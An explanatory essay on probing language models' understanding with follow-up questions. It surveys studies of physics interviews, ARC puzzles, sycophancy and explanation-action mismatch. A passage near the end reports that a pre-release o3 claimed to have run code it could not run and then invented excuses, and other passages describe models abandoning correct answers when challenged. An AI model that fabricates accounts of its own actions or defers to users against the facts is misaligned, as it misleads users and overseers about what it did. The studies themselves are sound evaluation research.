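A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that many people can recite a definition they cannot use. The two-puck interviews support this, since one student stated the work-energy theorem correctly and then failed to apply it. So by the framework's definition, stating the theorem is not a keystone for the theorem, and defining a haiku may not be a keystone for haikus.

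The post also complains that the researchers measured no human baseline and that doubling makes the rates look worse. The first complaint is serious, because if economics students who could define a mixed-strategy equilibrium also failed 40% of the generation tasks, the results would show little about how models differ from people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people would not make, and the rhyme is convincing, but they chose those examples to make that point. The complaint about doubling is fair for classification, where 27% is easier to interpret than 0.55, but the post goes too far by also halving the generation and editing rates.

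Other research has found that models make mistakes that look unlike people's. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Some models can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The survey also covers work by McCoy and colleagues, who found that models do worse when the correct answer is improbable text. Models that reason first do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. A model could therefore fail a changed case because the correct answer is an unusual sentence, and an interviewer could wrongly conclude that it didn't understand the physics.

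### Models of 2026

All the models in the 2025 experiments are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same approach to five newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus instead of haikus and payoff tables. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

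The ordinary test stops there, but Beger and colleagues also asked each model to write a program that applies the rule, judge whether five other pairs follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. The models solved 63% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because anyone is less likely to pass five tests than one. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 33% of the time.

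A closer match to the potemkin rate is how often a model went wrong on a puzzle for which it had written a correct program, here one that worked on all the puzzle's original examples. The counts in the paper give these shares for the five models together:

| Task, after a correct program | Wrong on public puzzles | Wrong on newly written puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a pair follows the rule | 7% | 19% |
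| Invent a new pair | 16% | 40% |
| Work backwards | 10% | 30% |

Models from 2026 still sometimes state a rule correctly and then break it. They do this less often on public puzzles than 2025 models did with literary and economic concepts, though the material is too different for a direct comparison. The researchers mostly ran the models with little reasoning time. Claude passed all five tests on 38% of public puzzles, but on 22% when they gave it no reasoning budget.

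Beger and colleagues also stress that when a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict their own rules. But a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the figure adds little beyond the fact that the answers were wrong. As in the earlier study, nobody measured how people would do. For the new puzzles, the researchers only checked that at least one colleague could solve each one in the ordinary way.

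### Follow-ups the model has already read

The models did much worse on the new puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote than on the public ones. The new puzzles are probably harder, but the public ones have also been online for years, and developers have reported training at least some models on them.

The same problem affects written examinations. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), 13.8% of MMLU questions are contaminated, meaning that they probably appeared in models' training data. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. The biggest falls came in the most contaminated subjects, although some people would also do worse on reworded questions, especially if the new wording were clumsier.

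A language model is at least as likely to have seen the interview questions. The puck comparison has been in print since 1987, together with the right answers, the usual wrong ones and an account of why students give the wrong ones. Someone who had read all of McDermott's papers would be a poor subject for the two-puck interview, and a language model may have seen every published follow-up question. A model's wrong answer to a familiar question is still informative, but a right answer is much weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a first-year student.

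The remedy is to write new changed cases. For example, someone could quickly push the pump's piston in until the volume halves, wait until the air cools back to 300 K, and then quickly halve the volume again. The second push starts from the same temperature as the first and compresses the air by the same factor, so the air again reaches 396 K. A model that applies the memorised formula to the whole process, as if no heat had escaped, will multiply 300 K by 4^0.4 and get 522 K. A model that relies on pressure will predict that the second push ends hotter than the first, because the pressure reaches 5.3 times its original value after the second push and only 2.6 times after the first. The interviewer can change the volumes, the waiting time and the surrounding temperature for each conversation and still work out the correct answer.

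A more drastic way is to change the laws of physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models had to work out the rules of invented worlds, which they could not have learned from a textbook. Each model had five attempts, and the three went wrong in different places. Claude Opus 4.7 failed twice because it stated a rule correctly but then dropped or distorted it when rewriting the rules in a usable form. No model described the physics correctly in words and then used the wrong physics in its calculations, which was the failure that had worried the researchers most. Fifteen attempts are too few to show that this failure is rare, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model that explains well calculates badly.

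### Giving way to the questioner

Students sometimes change an answer because they think the interviewer doubts it, and language models do the same. This deference is a form of what AI researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Boshi Wang, Xiang Yue and Huan Sun had ChatGPT debate problems with a simulated user who argued for a wrong solution. ChatGPT gave up the correct answer, often in response to absurd arguments, on a substantial share of the problems it could solve by itself.

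In the FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks, then replied with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" and gave no arguments. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Such a phrase contains no information about the question, so any good reasons a model had for its answer were just as good afterward.

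Challenging a model's answers can also improve them. In SycEval (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues disputed the answers that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Developers have since replaced all these models, so an interviewer needs to measure how often the model being interviewed defers instead of assuming these rates.

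To do that, the interviewer has to challenge right and wrong answers alike, in the same words. Suppose that three models each answer 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the interviewer then asks "Are you sure?" after every answer:

| Model | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way at random | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62 |
| Almost never changes | 4 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 77 |
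| Checks its answer again | 4 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 88 |

An interviewer who challenged only right answers could not tell the second model from the third, and might praise both for keeping their answers. If the interviewer challenged only wrong answers, the first model might seem to have found some of its mistakes, although it changes 30% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The altered answers in Mancoridis and colleagues' marking procedure serve the same purpose as challenging both kinds of answer, since they show whether a model accepts an answer because it is right or just because someone has put it forward.

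Models also change their answers when nobody has challenged them, because they choose each word partly at random. GPT-5.4 passed all five of Beger and colleagues' tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it passed them on only 146 puzzles in both. The interviewer therefore needs to know how often an answer changes when the question is repeated, and only changes beyond that rate count as deference. Neutral wording helps with models as it does with students, but even a neutral follow-up may suggest doubt. The interviewer can check this by comparing how often answers change after the follow-up with how often they change when the question is repeated.

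### What only a model can offer

A student remembers the first question when answering the second, so the first can affect the second answer. With a language model, the interviewer can prevent this by asking each question in a new conversation, as long as any feature that carries memories between conversations is switched off. Beger and colleagues gave every test in a new conversation so that writing the program could not help a model with the other tasks.

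In the pump example, the interviewer can put the water bath question to one fresh copy of the model, the ten-minute hold to another and the warrant question to a third. This removes the main reason for ordering the questions carefully. The interviewer can also ask all the questions in one conversation, and repeat it with fresh copies in several orders, to see how much the earlier questions helped.

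The interviewer can also repeat a question as often as necessary. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave it ten new versions of the tests for each. It passed 70% of the 200 attempts, and it passed all ten versions on five of the puzzles. If every puzzle had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all ten versions of a puzzle only about 3% of the time. It could apply some rules reliably and others only sometimes, and a single attempt would not have shown which were which.

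In a further experiment on these 20 puzzles, Beger and colleagues found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials when they gave five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when they gave one kind of test five times. This small advantage almost disappears when they leave out the task of inventing a new pair. For an interviewer with limited time, asking a good question several times may be nearly as useful as thinking of more questions.

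Finally, a model's reply depends on the text of the conversation so far, and the interviewer can change that text, including the model's own earlier replies. Suppose a model has said that the air in the pump gets hotter and has explained this by the first law. The interviewer makes three versions of the conversation. One keeps the explanation, another deletes it, and the third replaces it with "because the pressure rises, and more pressure means hotter". The interviewer then continues each version with the water bath question, perhaps twenty times.

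If nearly all the replies are "no change" in every version, the model can reason about the water bath regardless of what it appears to have said before. If they are correct only when the first-law explanation is present, the model needs that text to reach the answer. If they change to "hotter" only after the explanation is replaced, the model is being led by words it seems to have written itself, much as a student might defend an earlier remark to stay consistent. None of these results would show what produced the original answer, since the explanation came after it, so finding that out takes other experiments.

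In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) similarly varied how many earlier rounds of work a model could see while it tried to make programs run faster. When it could see five rounds, 33% of its changes helped, compared with only 20% when it could see ten. But on one program the success rate fell from 50% to zero, while on another it rose from zero to 40%. So how much of a conversation a model sees can greatly affect its results, even though seeing more isn't reliably better or worse.

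### When explaining and doing come apart

Chacón Sartori's main argument is more troubling for anyone who hopes to judge a model's understanding by its explanations. Two common assumptions failed in the paper's experiments, which mostly used Claude Opus 4.5. One is that someone who can explain why a method works can also use it, and the other is that someone who uses it well knows roughly why it works.

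In each round the model read some measurements, named the likely cause of the problem, chose a change and saw the result. In one task, it tried to speed up programs by adjusting the compiler, which translates code into processor instructions. It could see only indirect signs of what the processor was doing. In the other task, it adjusted the settings used to train a small image-recognition network and could see directly whether the training was going well. Chacón Sartori counted an action as correct if it improved the result, and an explanation as correct if the measurement the model named changed as predicted.

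| Task | Actions correct | Explanations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model recommended a change that it said would reduce cache misses, which are delays that occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran faster, but the miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the speedup must have come from something else. In the other task, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error from 0.77 to 1.17.

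The explanations were coherent in both tasks, so a reader could not have told from them which kind of failure was happening. Chacón Sartori concludes that coherence, a correct explanation, or a successful action is not enough on its own for understanding. The explanation must also fit the facts, and the action must be taken because of the explanation. Philosophers call this last condition the basing relation, and it is close to the question of whether a principle produced a particular answer.

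The measurements are less precise than the percentages suggest. An explanation that names the right cause can count as wrong if the measurement is too coarse to detect the effect, and a measurement can happen to change as predicted even if the explanation is wrong. The best speed-up on the program just described was only 1.3%, so some of the successes were small. Chacón Sartori accepts that two tasks cannot show how common the pattern is, and that they differed in more than how much the model could see. But the results include a counterexample to the idea that coherent explanations can always be trusted, and the argument depends only on that.

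*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers the best reply, though it discusses other experiments. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a language model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some crude, and that explaining a task and doing it may depend on different ones. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. This description of what happened is inaccurate, but the method it describes is correct, and the calculation Claude used was also sound.

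On this view, failing a task doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. The model may have a reliable mechanism that is inactive, wrongly applied or outweighed by a cruder one. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, models almost always failed to balance brackets until researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms already inside them, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%. They would say that GPT-4o likewise had some understanding of the rhyme scheme, since it could explain the scheme and recognise its mistake, even though that understanding did not control what it wrote.

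This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from a failed follow-up that a model understands nothing. But it doesn't help an interviewer infer one ability from another, and Queloz and Beckmann agree with Chacón Sartori on this point. With a student, a good explanation is decent evidence that the student can also make predictions and correct mistakes, although even that inference often failed in the puck interviews. With a model, the interviewer has to test explaining, predicting and finding errors separately, on several cases each.

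The interviewer also has to record how much reasoning the model could do before it answered, because a model that must reply at once may be unable to use what it has learned. In Chacón Sartori's study, more reasoning reduced the rate of mismatches between the model's explanations and its actions from 50% to 20%, but the programs ran no faster. The standard version of the model, which had the most mismatches, achieved the highest speed.

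## What follow-up questions have shown about language models

Since late 2022, researchers have questioned language models about their answers in physics, mathematics and general knowledge. Many wanted to know whether the models understood those answers, but their questions tested different things. Some required a model to apply a principle to a new case. Others asked for more facts about the same subject, or checked only whether a second answer agreed with the first. A good result on one kind of question is weak evidence about the others, because a model can repeat a false answer, and it can state many facts about gases without being able to use the first law of thermodynamics.

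### Physics conversations with ChatGPT

A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, physics education researchers Gregorcic and Pendrill asked it for the acceleration of a teddy bear thrown into the air when it reaches its highest point, a question familiar to most physics teachers. The answer is 9.8 m/s² downwards, for the same reason as with the ball that diSessa asked J about. *ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates* (Gregorcic and Pendrill, 2023) reports that the chatbot's answers were fluent, unreliable and often contradictory. The researchers then tried Socratic dialogue, in which a teacher asks questions to help the speaker notice and correct a mistake, but had little success.

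The question soon became too easy. In *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills*, Gregorcic, Polverini and Sarlah (2024) asked GPT-4 this question in ten separate conversations and got a correct answer every time. They then asked it a harder question, which was to describe the velocity-time graph of a ball that falls to the ground and bounces back to its starting height.

Suppose the ball falls 4.9 metres and upward velocities count as positive. After one second it hits the ground at −9.8 m/s. The bounce turns this into +9.8 m/s, and gravity brings the velocity back to zero one second later. The velocity drops by 9.8 m/s in each of the two seconds, so the graph slopes downwards both before and after the bounce, with a jump in between. GPT-4 described most of this correctly but said the line after the bounce slopes upwards.

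The researchers objected that the velocity would then never reach zero, and asked how the ball could stop at the top. GPT-4 agreed and corrected the slope. But when asked to compare the slopes before and after the bounce, it said they had opposite signs, repeating its original mistake. The researchers asked how this fitted with what it had said earlier, and it returned to the correct answer.

The first follow-up contained the argument against the mistake, so GPT-4 only had to accept it. The request to compare the slopes gave no such help and came closer to testing whether GPT-4 understood that gravity acts on the ball in the same way before and after the bounce. Gregorcic and colleagues point out that students relapse like this too, and that one moment of insight is poor evidence of lasting learning. However, students rarely have the corrected answer written in front of them when they relapse.

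The researchers mainly wanted to give trainee teachers something to practise on. In April 2023, 17 trainees in Sweden and Slovenia held 27 conversations with the older GPT-3.5. Twenty-one began with a wrong answer, and in 16 of those the trainees eventually got an answer they considered satisfactory. The 21 conversations took eight prompts on average. Like the figures after help in the puck interviews, this success rate measures performance with guidance.

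A University of Cambridge study gave ChatGPT-4 a changed version of a problem that distinguished using a shortcut from applying a principle. The study began with a problem from Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a boy how to draw a square with twice the area of another. The University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT seemed to think on the fly* recounts that the boy first suggests doubling the sides, which gives four times the area. The solution is to use the diagonal of the old square as the side of the new one.

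Nadav Marco and Andreas Stylianides gave ChatGPT the problem of doubling a square's area, then introduced errors, doubts and new versions. In one version, ChatGPT had to double the area of a rectangle without changing its proportions. It correctly said that the rectangle's diagonal would not work, but wrongly concluded that geometry offered no solution. Multiplying all of a shape's lengths by √2 doubles its area, and the diagonal of a square drawn on each side of the rectangle gives that side's new length. ChatGPT recognized that the diagonal shortcut fails for rectangles but, at least in that conversation, did not find the principle behind the shortcut.

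### Marking explanations as well as answers

Physics education researchers have also marked models' explanations separately from their answers, as the Washington group did with students' examinations. In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) used the Force Concept Inventory, a standard multiple-choice test on forces and motion. Seven of its 30 questions depended too much on pictures, so West asked the other 23 in words and requested an answer letter and a brief explanation for each. An explanation failed if it contained any mistake, however minor, that a trained physicist would not have made.

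ChatGPT-3.5 chose the right answer to 15 questions, but only 10 of its explanations for them passed, and the other five were nearly right. A month later, the new ChatGPT-4 answered 22 of 23 questions correctly, and 20 of its explanations passed. Its one wrong answer would have been right with air resistance, which the question did not rule out.

One of the nearly right explanations concerned a rocket drifting through deep space until its engine starts pushing it at right angles to its motion. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly said that the rocket speeds up, but added that it moves along a circular path. West calls this an unforced error, because nobody had asked about the path. The error was arguably more serious, because the explanation, taken literally, contradicts ChatGPT's answer. In steady circular motion, the force stays at right angles to the motion and does no work, so the speed doesn't change.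 The rocket in the question speeds up because its engine keeps pushing in a fixed direction while its path curves towards that direction.

West tested whether the models' answers were stable by having them regenerate each answer three times and by rewording some of the questions, but did not question them further about their explanations. ChatGPT-4 never changed its answer, while ChatGPT-3.5 mostly wavered on questions it had explained badly. These checks test consistency, so a model with a consistent misconception would pass them too.

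West believed that the models had probably not seen the inventory in training, because its solutions are hard to find online. Later researchers were less sure. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using a new test of relative motion that had never been online. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they put its 21 questions to three models 30 times each. For each of the 1,890 replies, they judged separately whether the model had described the picture correctly, whether its physics was right, and whether its chosen option followed from what it had written.

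Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, while 267 first-year physics students had averaged 62%. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and its score rose to about 85% with reasoning on. Most of the models' mistakes came from misreading pictures.

In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while Alice passes in a boat, and students have to say whether the drone is faster or slower from Alice's point of view than from the bank. It is always faster when the drone and the boat move at right angles. For example, if the drone flies at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s. About 84% of the students answered correctly. GPT-5.2 said in all 30 attempts that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. It had misread the drone's path as slanting along the river, and its answer would have been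 reasonable if that were true. An interviewer could have found the misreading by asking which way the drone was flying before asking anything about relative velocity.

Another question concerned a pendulum on a rigid rod in free fall. To someone falling with it, gravity seems to vanish and the rod keeps the weight moving in a circle at a steady speed. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 gave this answer 18 times out of 30. The other 12 times it got the physics wrong, deciding that the weight would move in a straight line and choosing "parabolic motion" as the closest option. With reasoning on, it was right every time, whereas its score on the drone question stayed near zero however much it reasoned.

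Some right answers also had wrong explanations. In one GPT-5.2 response about a container of water sliding down a rough slope, the explanation had the water's surface tilting more steeply than the slope, when friction makes it tilt less steeply. A mistake in interpreting the options then led to the correct choice. Tufino and colleagues worry that a student who asks for an explanation of a correct answer could learn false physics this way.

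Frontier models now solve a broad range of well-defined problem-set questions in physics almost perfectly. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6-Sol nevertheless averaged only 32.3% on CritPt, a set of difficult physics problems, and 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another demanding test. Expert reviewers found missing assumptions, badly defined problems and wrong reference solutions. Scores rose substantially after they repaired or removed the flawed questions and corrected the marking. An interviewer therefore learns very little about a current model from a correct answer about the pucks or the pump.

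### An automated interview in three steps

Using a model as the interviewer allows more of these conversations than a person could hold. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o question six models, including another copy of GPT-4o, on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

The interviewer first modifies the question. For example, the original question might be how much flour two five-pound cakes need if a two-pound cake needs 1.5 cups. The interviewer replaces 1.5 with *y*, which changes the answer from 7.5 cups to 5*y* cups. Remembering "7.5" no longer helps, but someone who sees that flour is proportional to weight can still answer.

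Next, the interviewer marks the answer and the working. If there is a mistake, it gives feedback without revealing the solution, and the model tries again. Finally, it asks a follow-up question. If the model answered correctly, the interviewer asks about its reasoning, such as how it worked out somebody's water consumption per mile. If the model failed, the interviewer asks about the concept or the meaning of the problem, to find out what went wrong.

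The columns for modified questions show the results of the first attempt and of the third, after two rounds of feedback.

| Model | Original questions | Modified, first attempt | Modified, third attempt | Follow-ups after success | Follow-ups after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 44.4% | 63.6% | 99% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.4% | 30.3% | 48.3% | 90% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8% | 25.4% | 55.2% | 91% | 22% |
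| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 12.8% | 30.0% | 89% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2% | 8.2% | 34.6% | 90% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 14.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% | 82% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the modified questions, and GPT-4o fell from 0.553 to 0.444. The interviewer also marked more strictly, because it required correct working, so the difference can't be read as the share of answers that GPT-4o had memorised. GPT-3.5, for instance, reached the right answer with mistakes in its working on 3% of the problems.

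Four of the researchers checked samples of the interviewer's work and found fault with 10.5% of its modified questions, 14.2% of its feedback and 6.2% of its follow-ups. If every faulty modification made a problem unanswerable, and GPT-4o would otherwise have solved these problems at its usual rate of 55%, the faults would account for about 6 of the 11 points GPT-4o lost. The true effect is probably smaller, since a faulty modification can still leave a problem solvable. With Llama 3.1 8B as the interviewer, 27% of the modifications and 42% of the feedback were faulty, so a weak interviewer could easily make a good model look worse than it is.

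The follow-up questions mainly tested whether the model could explain its solution consistently, so the 99% in the follow-up column is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. The interviewer was instructed to find out whether the model understood its solution or had memorised it, but to base the question only on the solution the model had just written. A model can often answer such a question by repeating or expanding a line of its own working, without applying the idea to anything new.

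The low scores after failure are hard to compare with the high scores after success, because the interviewer asked different questions. GPT-3.5's 56% after failure doesn't mean that it understood its failures better than GPT-4o did, since the two models failed on different problems. GPT-4o's overall follow-up score of 93% implies that only about 7% of its follow-ups came after a failure, so its 17% after failure is based on few questions. On a set of factual science questions, the follow-ups were about details that the model had left out of its first answer, so they tested extra knowledge. GPT-4o scored 93% on these follow-ups after a success and 50% after a failure.

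Kim and colleagues' best evidence on memorisation comes from an experiment in which they deliberately trained two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on the questions and answers from the MATH test. OLMoE then solved 84% of the original problems but only 8% of the modified ones, and Zephyr's score fell from 61% to 10%. Versions of OLMoE not trained on the test solved 7% to 10% of the original problems and 5% or 6% of the modified ones. Changing the problems exposed the memorised answers almost completely, before the interviewer asked any follow-up questions.

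KIEval (2024), by Zhuohao Yu and colleagues, keeps the opening question unchanged and tests the model in the conversation that follows. A second model, called the interactor, asks a series of questions on the same subject, each based on the last reply, and a third model scores the replies. Yu and colleagues found that training a model on the test questions raised its test scores but made it no better in conversation, and sometimes made it worse. This is more direct evidence that follow-ups can expose memorisation. However, these follow-ups mostly test extra knowledge, and a model could discuss a subject fluently for several rounds without having to derive anything from a law.

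Kim and colleagues estimate that a round of interviewing costs about 7 cents with their method, 14 cents with KIEval and $2.44 with a human evaluator, all at the same 2024 model's prices. The models they tested are now old, and *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* describes MATH as largely saturated by current ones. The ordinary MATH questions would therefore no longer separate the strongest models, but an interviewer could still modify harder problems in the same way.

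### Follow-ups that expose invented facts

Follow-up questions can also help detect false statements without an answer key. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues had one language model cross-examine another. The examiner asked several questions about a factual claim the other model had made, followed up on the replies and then judged whether the claim was true. The examiner could be another copy of the same model. They tested the method on models of the time, including ChatGPT, with claims from four sets of factual questions. It caught more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false.

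The method relies on invented facts contradicting each other. A model that guesses where someone was born may later name a school in a different country. But the method tests only consistency, so it would work poorly in the pump example. Someone who believes that higher pressure always means higher temperature can answer a long series of questions without contradicting themselves and still be wrong about the water bath.

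Ayush Agrawal and colleagues used an even simpler follow-up in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023). Models of that period often made up plausible titles of books and papers when a user asked for sources. The researchers asked the model who had written each title, several times, in separate conversations. The model tended to name the same authors each time if the work was real, but the names often varied if it was invented.

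Asking many fresh copies of a model who wrote a paper resembles Piaget's remedy for romancing, which was to question many children. Fresh copies are needed because a model can repeat the authors it has already named in the same conversation. The method can still make a real paper look false if the paper is obscure and the model doesn't recall who wrote it. It can also miss a false reference that appeared often in the training data, because the model may consistently give the same authors for it. The follow-up tests only whether the model's recall is stable and doesn't require it to apply a principle.

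In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit AI research laboratory, described a more persistent kind of fabrication in a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model could not run code in that conversation, but it gave a number and said it had used a Python program to find and check it. The number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the error to a copying mistake. When the user asked for the original number, o3 said it had lost it by closing the program. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

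More questions only produced more detail, as they did with Piaget's romancing children. Someone who didn't know which tools o3 had might well have believed it, because a copying mistake is an ordinary excuse and fits the rest of the story. Two facts from outside the conversation exposed the story: the number had other factors, and o3 could not run a program. The questions tested whether o3's account of its own actions agreed with the facts rather than whether it knew the mathematics, and it could probably have explained perfectly well how to check whether a number is prime.

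Transluce suggested several possible causes, one of which is that o3 wrote private reasoning before each reply and the system removed it before the next question. If the user then asked how o3 had found the number, the model could not look back at what it had done, and it may have made up a plausible story to continue the conversation. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so the case shows that this kind of failure can happen but doesn't show how often it happens now. It is still a good reason to treat "How did you get that?" differently from "Why is that true?"

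### Tests of the principle in 2026

Two studies from 2026 come closer to what a physics interviewer would want to know. One is the experiment in which models worked out the rules of invented worlds. In the simplest world, where force determines speed instead of acceleration, no model stated the right physics and then calculated with the wrong physics, but this mismatch appeared in the hardest world.

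In this imagined world, everything measurable loses 1% of its value every second, with no friction or other cause. After 100 seconds, a spinning top turns at about 37% of its original rate, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and a swinging weight keeps the same fraction of its amplitude. Across 15 attempts, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 60 numerical predictions. The models got the direction of change right in all 60, but got the size of the change wrong in 23.

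Most often, the models had used ordinary physics and assumed that energy was what decayed. A top's energy depends on the square of its rate of turning, so if the energy lost 1% per second, the rate would lose only about half a percent and would still be at about 60% after 100 seconds. "The top slows down" is correct either way. An interviewer who asked only for the direction of the change would have missed all 23 mistakes.

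It is less clear how many of these mistakes came from failing to apply a known rule. Each stage started in a new conversation, where the model worked from rules it had written itself. In 11 of the 15 attempts those rules were faulty, so a model could apply them correctly and still get a wrong number. But in the four attempts where the written rules passed, the models still got at least one prediction wrong.

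The last stage was also a kind of follow-up: each model received all its earlier work in a new conversation and had to say whether any step contained an error. Across all three worlds, 30 attempts contained an error, and in 22 of them the model reported none. A model's assurance that it has checked its reasoning is therefore weak evidence for an interviewer, at least for models like these.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 models in October 2026, including several released that year, to see whether a model that can calculate a physical limit will use it to reject an impossible design. One set of problems concerned steel beams. As the load on a beam increases, parts of it yield, until so much has yielded that the beam collapses. In the beam model, the load at which this happens is the most the beam can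 support.

Each problem asked for four quantities and a single label, "solved" or "cannot solve". Three of the quantities describe the beam and do not depend on the load. The fourth is the bending moment left in the beam after a stated load is applied and removed, which does not exist if that load exceeds the collapse load. In separate conversations, Yang and Wang asked the models to calculate only the collapse load. They ran the same test with spinning disks, which burst above a certain speed. They also included beams and disks that could withstand the stated load or speed, to check whether a model was just rejecting every problem.

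| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Possible designs wrongly rejected | Limits calculated accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 of 20 | 0 of 38 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 18 of 38 | 8 of 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
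| Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 38 | 9 of 10 |

If the test had left out the possible designs, GPT-6-Luna would have looked almost as good as the best two models. Opus 5 had the opposite problem. In one case the beam could carry at most 1.701 times its reference load, but the problem specified 2.211 times, 30% too much. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a value for the leftover moment and labelled the problem "solved". The student in the puck interview had also stated everything needed for the conclusion without drawing it.

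"Solved" was arguably a fair label for a problem with three valid answers out of four, since the original instructions were unclear about such cases. When Yang and Wang told Opus 5 to decline if any quantity had no valid value, it rejected 10 of the 20 impossible beams, compared with 3 when they tested the old wording at the same time. The beam problems also left one assumption about the supports unstated. Stating that assumption, and that the numbers were exact, helped only a little. Opus 5 then rejected 5 of the 20, and it wrote that the load was impossible in 13 of the 15 it accepted.

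Yang and Wang then made 80 new designs, half of them impossible, this time stating every assumption. Opus 5 still accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs in its full answers. In separate conversations, Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed without failing. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was asked only about the beams, also made no mistakes on this question.

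Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the two questions about understanding separately. Opus 5 could tell that a design was impossible when asked only that, so its full answers alone would have understated its understanding. But it often failed to act on that ability in its full answers, which the short question alone would not have shown. Yang and Wang add that the short question cannot show what the model had detected while writing a full answer, because the two tasks ran in separate conversations.

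This test is already too easy for the best models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the two main sets, including some that were only 0.01% over the limit, and did not reject any possible ones. An interviewer would need a different kind of problem to find where these models begin to fail.

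## Testing whether the cited principle produced the answer

Opus 5 could tell that a beam was too weak for its load when that was the only question, but it often accepted such beams in a longer answer. So an interviewer who knows that a model can use a principle still doesn't know whether the model used it on a particular occasion. Asking for the reason doesn't settle this, because the reply to "What guarantees that the air gets hotter?" is a new answer, which the speaker may have put together to support a conclusion they had already reached.

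### Reasons people find afterwards

People also justify answers after the fact. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asking 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

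In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". That may well have been true, and it would be a good reason, so nobody could have spotted the omission from the reply alone.

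Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by working out what could plausibly have caused it. They gave 152 students a sad scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage did not detectably change how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect. Students who read the scene without the passage were shown it afterwards, and they predicted much the same effect.

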